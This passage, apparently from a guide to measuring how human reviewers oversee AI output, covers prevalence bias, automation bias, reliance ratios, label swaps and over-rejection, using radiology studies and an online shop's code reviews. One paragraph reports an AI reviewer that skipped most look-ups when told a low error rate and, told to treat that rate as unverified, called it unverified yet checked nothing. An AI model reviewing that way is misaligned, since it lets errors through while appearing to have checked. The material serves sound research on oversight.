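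Here β moves every answer up or down, and α spreads the answers out or draws them together. Correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 60%, probably because an honest but unsure judge will rarely give a cell more than a 50% chance of being a blast when only 20% are blasts. But when the researchers also corrected the nine-person averages, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The shop could correct its programmers' suspicion ratings the same way if several people rated each change.

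AI models trained on the labels reproduced part of the bias. Those trained on the yes-or-no labels from the group with 20% feedback missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% in the labels themselves.

### What an enriched test does to its readers

Medical researchers call a test enriched when it contains a larger share of disease cases than ordinary practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared an enriched test with the original clinical decisions on the same mammograms. The test included 379 women who developed breast cancer within two years of a screening and 379 who did not. Three radiologists read the images in pairs and settled doubtful cases by discussion, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI system's scores and markings.

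| | Original screening | Enriched test, no AI | Enriched test, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| d′ | 2.43 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| c | +0.93 | −0.22 | +0.20 |

Nobody had told the radiologists that half the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that they gradually realised it and unconsciously became readier to raise an alarm. The shift in c, calculated here from the published counts, fits that explanation, but the fall in d′ shows that something else also changed. Unlike the original readers, the test readers could not see earlier mammograms, biopsy histories or reported symptoms, which probably made healthy women harder to clear. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the rise in false alarms came from the share of cancers, but it does show that error rates in an enriched test can be very different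 from those at work.

Adding the AI reduced the share of cancers found by 7% in relative terms and raised the share of healthy women cleared by 28%. The AI's alarm threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancers are rare, and the radiologists moved towards its verdicts. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed. Their d′ still rose, so the AI appears to have improved their discrimination as well as making them readier to clear women. But the AI session always came second, so practice could have contributed.

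### The share people are told and the share they see

The students who missed half the blasts knew how rare blasts were, whereas the radiologists in the enriched test had to work out the prevalence themselves. What reviewers are told about prevalence can affect their decisions even when the cases stay the same. Lyu and colleagues describe a study that gave three groups of radiologists different information about how common disease was in one set of chest X-rays. The information had no significant effect on how much disease they found, but it reduced the share of healthy patients they cleared.

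*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how an AI reviewer behaves when the stated share of flawed cases differs from the true share. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs written by another AI, each with nine figures that the reviewer could look up in company filings. Of these briefs, 30% contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 9 of 40 briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through.

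The reviewer had followed its instructions. The prompt counted each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes out of 600). Adding an instruction to treat the claimed track record as unverified made little difference. With that instruction, 26 of 40 reviews called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo notes that the experiment gives no direct evidence about people. However, organisations often give human reviewers a vendor's accuracy figure, and anyone who believes it has a reason to check less.

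The shop should therefore record both the share of flawed cases and what it told programmers about it. If programmers normally know the tool's track record, they should also know it during the test. The shop can measure the effect of such information without deceiving anyone. For example, it could give two groups the same cases, telling one that about 1% of changes at work are flawed and the other that the test contains more flawed changes than usual.

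### Paying for vigilance

Even a reviewer with perfect concentration may stop checking if the reward no longer justifies the effort. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which an organisation must pay more to keep people looking for errors as the AI makes fewer of them.

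Suppose a careful review takes effort that a programmer values at $2 and always finds and repairs any flaw, and the company pays a fixed sum for each change that turns out correct. A programmer who merges everything unread is still paid for every change the AI got right, so careful review earns extra only on the flawed ones. To make careful review worthwhile, the payment per correct change must be at least $2 divided by the share of changes that are flawed, which is $10 if 20% are flawed and $200 if 1% are.

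In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. Under any payment rule that depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. More elaborate bonus schemes can slow the growth but not stop it. Random spot checks don't solve the problem either, because most of the outputs they cover were already right before review.

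The proposed remedy is to deliberately insert errors into the AI's output and pay reviewers a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of changes contain an inserted flaw and the bonus is $40, a careful review earns an average of $2 however good the AI is. This works only if reviewers can't tell the inserted flaws from the AI's own. The model also leaves out false rejections, so the shop should pay the bonus only for naming or repairing the defect, and impose some penalty for rejecting sound work.

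These models assume that people weigh only money and effort, but a programmer who takes pride in the job may keep reading regardless. Still, Bastani and Cachon's argument implies that an organisation might reasonably prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reached a similar conclusion from a model and a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some of them with algorithmic recommendations. A catch rate the shop measured when one change in five was flawed may therefore be out of date once the tool improves, even with the same programmers.

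### Choosing the mix

It is tempting to run a balanced test and then adjust the results to the real flaw share. The usual method takes the catch rate and false-rejection rate from the test and applies them to the expected numbers of flawed and sound cases at work. This assumes that the rates stay put when the share changes. The hospital study by Evans and colleagues shows what happens if they don't. Take 10,000 cases, of which 100 are flawed:

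| | Rates from the balanced session | Rates measured at about 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 12 | 30 |
| False rejections | 2,673 | 1,980 |

Reweighting predicts fewer than half of the misses and about a third more false rejections than occurred. These errors don't cancel out in a weighted total. If one miss counts as much as 100 false rejections, the predicted total is too low, at 3,873 against an actual 4,980. If a miss counts as much as ten, the predicted total is too high, at 2,793 against an actual 2,280.

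In the enriched mammography test, radiologists raised 71 fewer false alarms among the 379 healthy women when they used AI. Applied to 10,000 women of whom 0.5% have cancer, the same rate of reduction would prevent about 1,860 false alarms, far more than the roughly 160 those women would have had at the original readers' rate.

Matching the real share avoids this problem, but it can take a lot of reviewing time. If 20% of changes are flawed, the shop needs 250 changes to include 50 flawed ones. If 1% are flawed, it needs 5,000, which would take more than 830 hours at ten minutes each. Matching is therefore practical only where flaws are fairly common. It also works only if programmers have the same information and feedback as in their jobs.

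A balanced test needs 100 changes, or about 17 hours, to include the same 50 flawed cases. It is the most efficient way to compare how well programmers tell flawed changes from sound ones, an ability that in most studies changes little with the share of flawed cases. It is less reliable for measuring whether they lean towards accepting or rejecting changes. People may keep their working habits at first, as in the study by Lyu and colleagues, where professionals who began without feedback leaned towards "not a blast" even though half the cells were blasts. But they may drop those habits as they notice how many cases are flawed.

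Testing reviewers in separate blocks with different shares of flawed changes shows whether the rates rise, fall or stay the same as the share changes. With 20 flawed changes in each, blocks at 50%, 20% and 5% would need 40, 100 and 400 changes, which would take 90 hours in total to review. The shop shouldn't just extend the trend to 1%, because a straight line through three blocks could easily miss a shift in the rates below 5%.

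One block can also affect how people judge the next. In Wolfe's study of skin lesions, 803 people classified images in blocks of 80, with or without feedback, and with 20% or 50% cancers. After a block with feedback and few cancers, people were less inclined to report cancer in the next block. After one with feedback and many cancers, they were more inclined to. The effect lasted throughout the next block, however long people had waited between the two. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next. The shop should hold back feedback until the end and vary the order of the blocks, or give each block to a different group.

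For flaws as rare as 1%, the most practical approach is to use a balanced test to measure how well reviewers tell flawed outputs from sound ones, and to plant a few flawed cases in real work to measure how many they catch there. Testing reviewers in blocks with different shares of flawed cases takes longer, but it is worth the time when an organisation wants to know how a better AI tool would change its reviewers' behaviour.

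How often each kind of flaw appears matters, as well as the total number of flaws. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a game to see how well people find types of target that rarely appear. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If security holes are much rarer than calculation errors at work, a test with equal numbers of each could overstate how many security holes programmers catch.

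### The order of cases

A run of flawed changes can act like a short block with a high flaw share. Researchers have used this effect deliberately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven remedies for missing rare targets, and only one raised detection. That remedy placed bursts of trials with many targets and with feedback among ordinary trials without feedback. It also increased false alarms.

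A practice round with feedback at the start of a test is also a burst. If half the code changes in it are flawed, programmers may begin the scored part more inclined to reject changes than they are at work. To avoid this, the shop can use practice only to explain the review screen, or give the practice cases the same share of flaws as the job.

The test's opening cases may set expectations in the same way, which is why Beck and colleagues manipulated the first three in an experiment. If 20 of 40 changes are flawed, a random order will make the first three all flawed or all sound about 23% of the time. A single failure may also make people more wary, as it seemed to in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. If every programmer sees the same order, effects like these look like differences in the difficulty of the cases. A new random order for each programmer spreads these effects across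 the cases, and recording each case's position lets the shop check whether rejections rise or fall as the test goes on.

Tidying up a random order can make it predictable. If the shop never allows more than three flawed changes in a row, a programmer who notices can accept the change after a run of three without reading it. Strict alternation is even more predictable. If exactly half the changes are flawed, anyone who knows this and keeps count can also work out the last few answers. To avoid this, the shop can decide each case with a separate coin toss, which in a 40-case test would usually produce between 14 and 26 flawed changes. It can also choose the total at random from a narrower range and keep it secret.

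## Measuring automation bias

Automation bias and inability to see a flaw both produce misses, so a catch rate can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an unaided baseline, which consists of comparable verdicts on the same cases from people who haven't seen the AI's answer.

### Deference or inability

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) collected such a baseline in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They read the set once without AI and then three more times, at least a month apart, with results from what they believed were AI programs. The experimenters had made up the results and deliberately got 12 wrong, labelling eight healthy patients "abnormal" and four cancers "normal". The table shows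 what happened on those 12 cases in one of the AI sessions.

| | Without AI | With a wrong AI result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients sent for follow-up | 51.4% | 86.0% | 34.6 points |
| Cancers not followed up | 2.7% | 33.0% | 30.3 points |

A wrong AI result added a little over 30 percentage points to the radiologists' error rate in both rows. The middle column alone exaggerates the effect of false alarms relative to false all-clears, because the radiologists sent half of those healthy patients for follow-up even without AI. These estimates are rough, since the analysis covers only five radiologists and four missed cancers.

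An experiment without a baseline is much harder to interpret. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced radiologists graded 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

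Experienced radiologists are presumably better at grading mammograms anyway, so a gap between them and less experienced radiologists doesn't by itself show that experience protects people from automation bias. Measuring how much of the gap comes from skill and how much from resistance to the AI requires unaided grades for the same cases. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis that covers a mammography experiment on automation bias, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

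*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence on experience. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. They read every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In ten scans, the AI had flagged a vessel that two senior specialists agreed was harmless.

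Without AI, the three trainees rated these vessels "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings, the three general radiologists in 18 and the three specialists in 19. When the AI falsely flagged the vessels, the counts were 7, 14 and 19. Only the trainees' ratings changed significantly. Because the groups gave similar ratings without AI, a general difference in skill at clearing these vessels can't explain the gap with AI, although three readers per group is very few.

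The trainees also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false alarms, up from nine. A hospital might well accept the extra scans in order to find more aneurysms.

### Separate groups, second answers and swapped labels

The simplest way to get a baseline is to give the same cases to two groups, only one of which sees the AI's answers. Bernstein and colleagues cite a mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues that did this. When a computer aid failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers with the aid reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it. Readers with the aid therefore missed 79% of these cancers, but they would probably have missed 54% without it, so the aid accounts for the other 25 percentage points.

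With separate groups, nobody sees a case twice or has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The main drawback is that the groups may differ in skill, so the test needs a lot of people. With 20 programmers in each group and one flawed case, the margin of error on the difference is about 30 percentage points. You also can't tell from the comparison who was misled. A 25-point gap could mean the AI completely misled a quarter of the reviewers, or that it made everyone a little less careful.

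Another option is the advice task, in which each person answers before and after seeing the AI's answer. This shows which answers changed, but it probably understates automation bias in ordinary review. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may be reluctant to abandon an independent first decision, and that many real jobs don't include one.

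Leaving several weeks between the two answers, as Kim and colleagues did, makes people less likely to defend the first one. But people don't always give the same answer to a hard case, even without advice. Suppose 5% of a reviewer's right answers turn wrong between two unaided sessions, and 12% turn wrong when the second session includes wrong AI advice. The advice then accounts for only about seven of the 12 percentage points, but an evaluator who hadn't run a second unaided session would attribute all 12 to it.

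The order of the sessions matters too. Bernstein and colleagues always ran the session without AI first, so practice or boredom could have affected the later ones. Kim and colleagues avoided this by giving readers AI for half the scans in each session and swapping the halves in the next session. But working with AI can still affect later work without it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe their earlier finding that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed. If that happens, a baseline measured afterwards will be too low, and the AI will seem less harmful than it was.

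None of these methods suits the online shop's code reviews very well. A reviewer can answer a yes-or-no question about an X-ray without seeing the AI's answer, but a programmer can't review a forty-line change without seeing it. The shop could instead show every reviewer the same change, telling half of them that an AI wrote it and half that a colleague did. Any difference between the two groups' verdicts should then come from the label.

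A label swap is narrower than an unaided baseline because it measures only whether reviewers treat work differently when they think an AI produced it. If programmers approve a colleague's broken change as readily as an AI's, the swap will show no effect, even if they would have found the bug by checking the code carefully. The result also depends on whether people believe the label, and it can reflect prejudice against AI work as easily as deference to it.

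To learn whether a programmer missed a bug because they lacked the ability to catch it, the shop can point to the lines that contain the bug after the test and ask the programmer what those lines do. A programmer who still can't see the bug probably lacked the knowledge to catch it. One who sees it at once might have caught it by reading those lines closely, though being shown where to look makes the bug much easier to find.

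### Two ratios and their denominators

For tests in which people answer twice, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, proposed two ratios, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, developed further:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice
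- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. When someone gives the right answer, gets the same answer from the AI and keeps it, the result doesn't show whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Suppose the online shop uses an AI to sort 200 customer complaints into "refund due" and "no refund". A clerk judges each complaint, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision.

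| Clerk's first answer | AI's answer | Complaints | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 116 | 116 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 44 | 22 | 22 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The clerk corrected 22 of 44 wrong answers after correct advice, so relative AI reliance is 50%. The clerk kept 18 of 24 right answers after wrong advice, so relative self-reliance is 75%.

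The AI was wrong about 40 complaints. The clerk had already got 16 of these (40%) wrong alone, and ended up agreeing with the AI on 22 (55%). The 55% agreement rate therefore overstates automation bias, because the AI's answers added only six errors, or 15 percentage points.

Those six errors can produce very different headline rates:

| Six right answers overturned, as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
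| All 200 complaints | 3% |
| The 40 complaints the AI got wrong | 15% |
| The 28 times the clerk switched to the AI's answer | 21% |
| The 24 right answers followed by wrong advice | 25% |

A company selling the AI could quote 3% and a critic could quote 25%, and both would be accurate. The 25% is the best guide to how easily wrong advice sways this clerk. The 3% also depends on how often the AI is wrong, so it would fall if the AI improved, even if the clerk was still as easy to mislead. The 3% is useful to the shop because it shows how many extra errors to expect per 100 complaints, if the test resembles ordinary work.

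In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, because in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates an expert moved from the right side of the line to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. Those 38 were 57% of the 67 estimates that crossed the line to the AI's side. Experts who were right and then got wrong advice must have switched more than 7% of the time, because the 560 include estimates where the AI was right. For example, if the AI was wrong about five of the 20 images, and the experts were at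 first right about those 80% of the time, they would have received wrong advice after 112 right answers and changed 38 of them, or 34%.

Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates depend on how many AI errors each test contains, so similar figures don't show that doctors in the different studies were equally easy to mislead. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since an expert's estimate can shift from 26% to 24% over two weeks and cross the cutoff without any advice.

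Despite these errors, the AI improved the experts' work overall. Their average distance from the correct percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. Time pressure didn't make overturned answers more common, with 19 in each condition. Those answers were an average of 27.8 points from the correct percentage under the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance.

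### When answers are numbers

A cut-off throws away information when the answer is a percentage or a price. Researchers often use the weight of advice instead, which is the share of the distance to the AI's answer that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is undefined when the first answer matches the AI's, and negative when the pathologist moves away from the advice.

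Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. As they acknowledge, this variant ignores whether the expert moved toward or away from the AI's estimate. If the pathologist who said 40% later says 30%, moving away from the AI's 60%, the reliance score is still 0.25, so ordinary variation between sessions looks like reliance. They also fitted a statistical model that accounts for direction. In that model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

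More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Weight of advice can't show whether they were right to do so, because it rises equally whether the AI estimate a person follows is good or bad. Evaluators need to report it alongside the person's accuracy with and without the AI.

### Reading the two ratios together

A clerk who never changes an answer scores 100% on relative self-reliance, so a high score isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. The two ratios add up to 100% for someone who switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. The more the sum exceeds 100%, the better the person tells good advice from bad. The complaints clerk's sum is 125%, because the clerk switched in 50% of cases where the AI was right and kept the original answer in 75% of cases where it was wrong.

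In the 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Half the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced the AI.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
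| Sum | 101.5% | 108.4% |

Without explanations, participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of cases when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. The researchers took the low rate of switching to wrong answers as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similarity of the two rates looks more like stubbornness than discernment. On their own, participants were right only 55.5% of the time, little better than chance, so many of the correct first answers they kept must have been lucky guesses. The explanations may have helped a little, but the rise in AI reliance was only just significant.

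The ratios also become unreliable when a reviewer is very good. If a clerk gets only four complaints wrong at first, their relative AI reliance is based on at most four cases. The shop should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentages.

Overall accuracy can hide the same distinction. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right 70% of the time. A person who accepts 70% of its answers could be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which answers they accept. Someone who accepts answers at random will be right 58% of the time on average if they accept 70% of them, and 66% if they accept 90%. A new review screen could therefore raise accuracy by making people accept more answers, without helping them spot errors.

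### The same mark under two labels

In the largest recent label swap, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five parts were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark themselves. The mark was too low in the harsh version, where four parts were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too high in the lenient version, where one part was correct and the fair mark was 2.

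When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their final marks were on average about 1.6 points from the fair mark with the AI label and 1.4 with the human label. The difference was 0.20 points, or about 14% of the gap under the human label. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.30 points, or 22%.

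When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The average gap was 1.81 points with the AI label and 1.93 with the human one. The adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from a 0.63-point decrease to a 0.41-point increase, so the label may still have had an effect. A combined analysis found a significant difference between the label's effects on harsh and lenient marks.

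The explanation for this pattern is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect on harsh marks to teachers' views of the grader's ability. But teachers rated ability after choosing a mark, so the mark may have influenced the ratings. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

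The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those most confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the margins of error overlap. Still, the results give no reason to assume that people who are confident with technology are better at catching an AI's mistakes.

Goulas and colleagues measured how much more teachers deferred to an AI than to a human colleague. Their experiment can't show the full influence of the proposed mark, because every teacher saw one. Even teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks well below the fair one on average. A third group, with the checklist but no proposed mark, would have shown how much of that gap came from the proposed 5 and how much from teachers' own ideas about marking.

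Among family doctors, an AI label had the opposite effect. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a test result. Some were told that the result came from a dipstick, a common urine test, and others that it came from an AI tool with the same accuracy. A dipstick result moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and an AI result moved them by 41% less.

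About a third of the doctors who saw AI results (34.1%) barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 6.7% of those who saw dipstick results. The doctors already knew the dipstick test well, so unfamiliarity with the AI may explain some of the difference. The correct response also differed between the two experiments, because the doctors should have used the result and the teachers should have changed the mark. An organisation can't assume from either experiment that its own reviewers will trust an AI too much or too little.

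### When following the AI is sensible

The complaints clerk example shows a problem with all these measures. The AI was right on 80% of the complaints, and the clerk's final answers were right on 78%. A clerk who copied the AI every time would have done slightly better, despite a relative self-reliance of zero. Copying would have meant abandoning 24 right answers, but it would also have corrected all 44 wrong answers where the AI was right.

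An overturned right answer is therefore poor evidence of bias on its own. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an AI's errors are random and impossible to recognise, a person should always follow the AI when it is more accurate than they are, and never when it is less accurate. Judging each answer separately helps only when something indicates which answers are wrong.

Test design can make reasonable trust in an AI look like automation bias. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time and didn't tell participants how accurate it was. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Someone who started with no idea how good the AI was could reasonably put the chance that the next suggestion was right at about 92%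 (11 ÷ 12, by Laplace's rule of succession), but only 70% of the remaining suggestions were right.

The answer to this objection is to compare what people did with the best use they could have made of the evidence they had. For a yes-or-no question, let *c* be the probability that the clerk's first answer is right and *a* the AI's accuracy. If the AI disagrees, the odds that the clerk is right are:

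[*c*/(1 − *c*)] × [(1 − *a*)/*a*]

When a clerk and an AI disagree, the clerk should follow whichever is more likely to be right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a clerk who was 70% sure should now be only 37% sure, and should switch to the AI's answer. A clerk who was 90% sure should still be 69% sure, and should not switch. Switching is therefore reasonable for the first clerk and a mistake for the second, whether or not the AI turns out to be right.

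To use the rule, the shop needs to know the AI's accuracy on similar cases and give the clerk that figure. It should also check how often the clerk is right at a given level of confidence. If the clerk is right only 75% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure, *c* is 0.75. The formula assumes that the two answers are equally likely beforehand and that the clerk and the AI make mistakes independently. The second assumption is doubtful if they both read the same misleading complaint.

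Huang and colleagues applied this kind of standard to the Danish doctors. They told the doctors that the test detected 80% of infections and cleared 60% of uninfected patients. If the estimated chance of infection starts at 50%, a positive result should raise it to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%, so a negative result should change the estimate more. Doctors who used the AI responded about correctly to positive results but too weakly to negative ones. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative result from an equally accurate dipstick test.

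In another part of the experiment, doctors saw both an AI result and a dipstick result. Some of them knew that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the separate result gave them no new information. These doctors still changed their estimates almost exactly as much as doctors who had received two independent results. Counting overturned answers wouldn't reveal this error, because a doctor can use the same evidence twice and still be right about the patient.

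Professional radiologists made similar mistakes in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). They gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, though extra information about the patient did.

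The rational-deference objection is much weaker when a reviewer can easily check the answer. The Greek teachers had a list of correct and incorrect parts, and the students in Skitka's flight simulation had gauges they knew were always right. Both groups should have consulted that evidence, however good the AI's record was. If checking takes an hour and prevents only a trivial error, skipping the check may be sensible, so a fair standard also has to account for the reviewer's time.

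### Records, boxes and warnings

Some people follow an AI without believing it. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up on an AI's finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. In a test that records only their decisions, they would appear to have believed the finding. Testers can tell the difference by asking reviewers separately what they think is there and what they would do about it.

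Bernstein and colleagues tested whether a permanent record adds to this pressure. They told the radiologists in one AI session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. When the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists sent 86.0% of healthy patients for follow-up if the results would be kept and 80.5% if they would be deleted. This difference was statistically significant but amounts to about two of 40 decisions. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists also missed it in 33.0% of cases with kept results and 26.7% with deleted results, a difference that could be due to chance.

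In a further session, with the results kept on file, the AI also drew a box around any suspicious area. The radiologists missed only 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had called normal. Those X-rays had no box, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays left the radiologists more attention for these. But this session always came last, after the radiologists had already seen the same X-rays three times.

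Adding a warning takes less work than redesigning a screen. Vicente and Matute tested warnings with a made-up disease, diagnosed by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. In their first experiment, 175 students classified 60 samples with suggestions from an AI. The AI misclassified ten of them, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

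In the second half of the AI's errors, students who had read "20% wrong" followed fewer of them than students who had read nothing. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but they found no significant difference when they compared the two wordings directly. The students who had read nothing guessed the AI's error rate most accurately (22.3% against a true 16.7%), yet they still followed its errors.

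In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. The warning again gave some protection, but people who used the AI still made more errors than those who worked without it, so a test with no unaided group would have overstated the warning's success.

The main measure in the first experiment covered only the samples the AI got wrong, so it can't show whether a warning also makes people reject correct suggestions.

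## Measuring over-rejection

The false-rejection rate shows how often a reviewer rejects sound outputs but not why, and each cause needs a different remedy. If a programmer at the online shop rejects 20 of 80 changes that the answer key labels sound, but those 20 labels are wrong, more training for the programmer won't help.

Some false rejections are honest mistakes. For example, a programmer might read the refund code carefully but wrongly conclude that it charges tax twice. Such a programmer names a specific fault and will usually withdraw the objection after running the code. False rejections have at least five other possible causes.

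### Five other reasons for rejecting sound work

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Reflexive rejection | The programmer opened no files and ran no tests, and rejected sound and flawed changes alike |
| Dislike of AI work | The programmer would accept the same change from a colleague |
| Stricter standard | The stated reason is true, but the written standard allows the fault |
| Rational caution | Rejections become rarer when a miss would do less harm |
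| Wrong reference answer | Experts who don't know the verdict find a real fault |

Before trying to explain a rejection, the shop should check the reference answer, because the rejection may have been right. If a second reviewer independently names the same fault, experts should judge the case again without seeing the old label or anyone's verdict.

Logs of time spent and tests run can reveal reflexive rejection, but an expert who sees the problem at once may also reject a change quickly. Suppose half the changes in a test are flawed, and a programmer rejects 20 changes in under a minute each. If 18 of those 20 are flawed, the programmer is both fast and accurate. If only ten are, the quick rejections are no more accurate than rejecting changes at random.

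If a reviewer is applying a stricter standard, the reasons they give should show it. The programmer might complain about a confusing variable name, which the shop's standard allows, while a second reviewer who follows the standard accepts the change. But people can also invent reasons. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed students real code changes with false author labels, some of which named a machine. According to *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025), students who admitted a bias against machine-made code justified the bias by saying such code was too complex and hard to understand, although people had written it. The shop should therefore check each reason against the code.

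The shop can use the label swap, in which some reviewers think a colleague wrote the change, to identify dislike of AI work. But a gap between the labels could also mean that reviewers want more evidence before they accept AI work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept changes without asking for further explanation, once the changes had passed automated checks. They were less willing when the change was AI-made, for all eight types of change. The drop was largest for refactors, which reorganise code without altering what it does. For these, 146 respondents rated the AI-made change lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher.

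These are answers to a questionnaire, and people may behave differently at work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which asks matched questions about the evidence reviewers want before approving human and AI changes, has the same limitation. The shop could learn more by attaching a full explanation to half the changes under each label. If the gap between labels disappears for the explained changes, the programmers wanted evidence, but if it remains, they probably object to the source.

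Rational caution depends on the stakes, so a cautious programmer should reject fewer changes if the shop can undo a bad one within a minute. Someone who rejects changes to banners as readily as changes to payment code isn't weighing the harm a bad change could do. Suspicion ratings also help identify caution, because a cautious programmer may reject a change while rating it as probably sound.

By varying the label or the stakes, the shop can learn why programmers reject changes, but only across many verdicts. It can't make a programmer forget a change and judge it again under a different label, so it will rarely know for certain why someone rejected a particular change.

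### Rejecting work that others had merged

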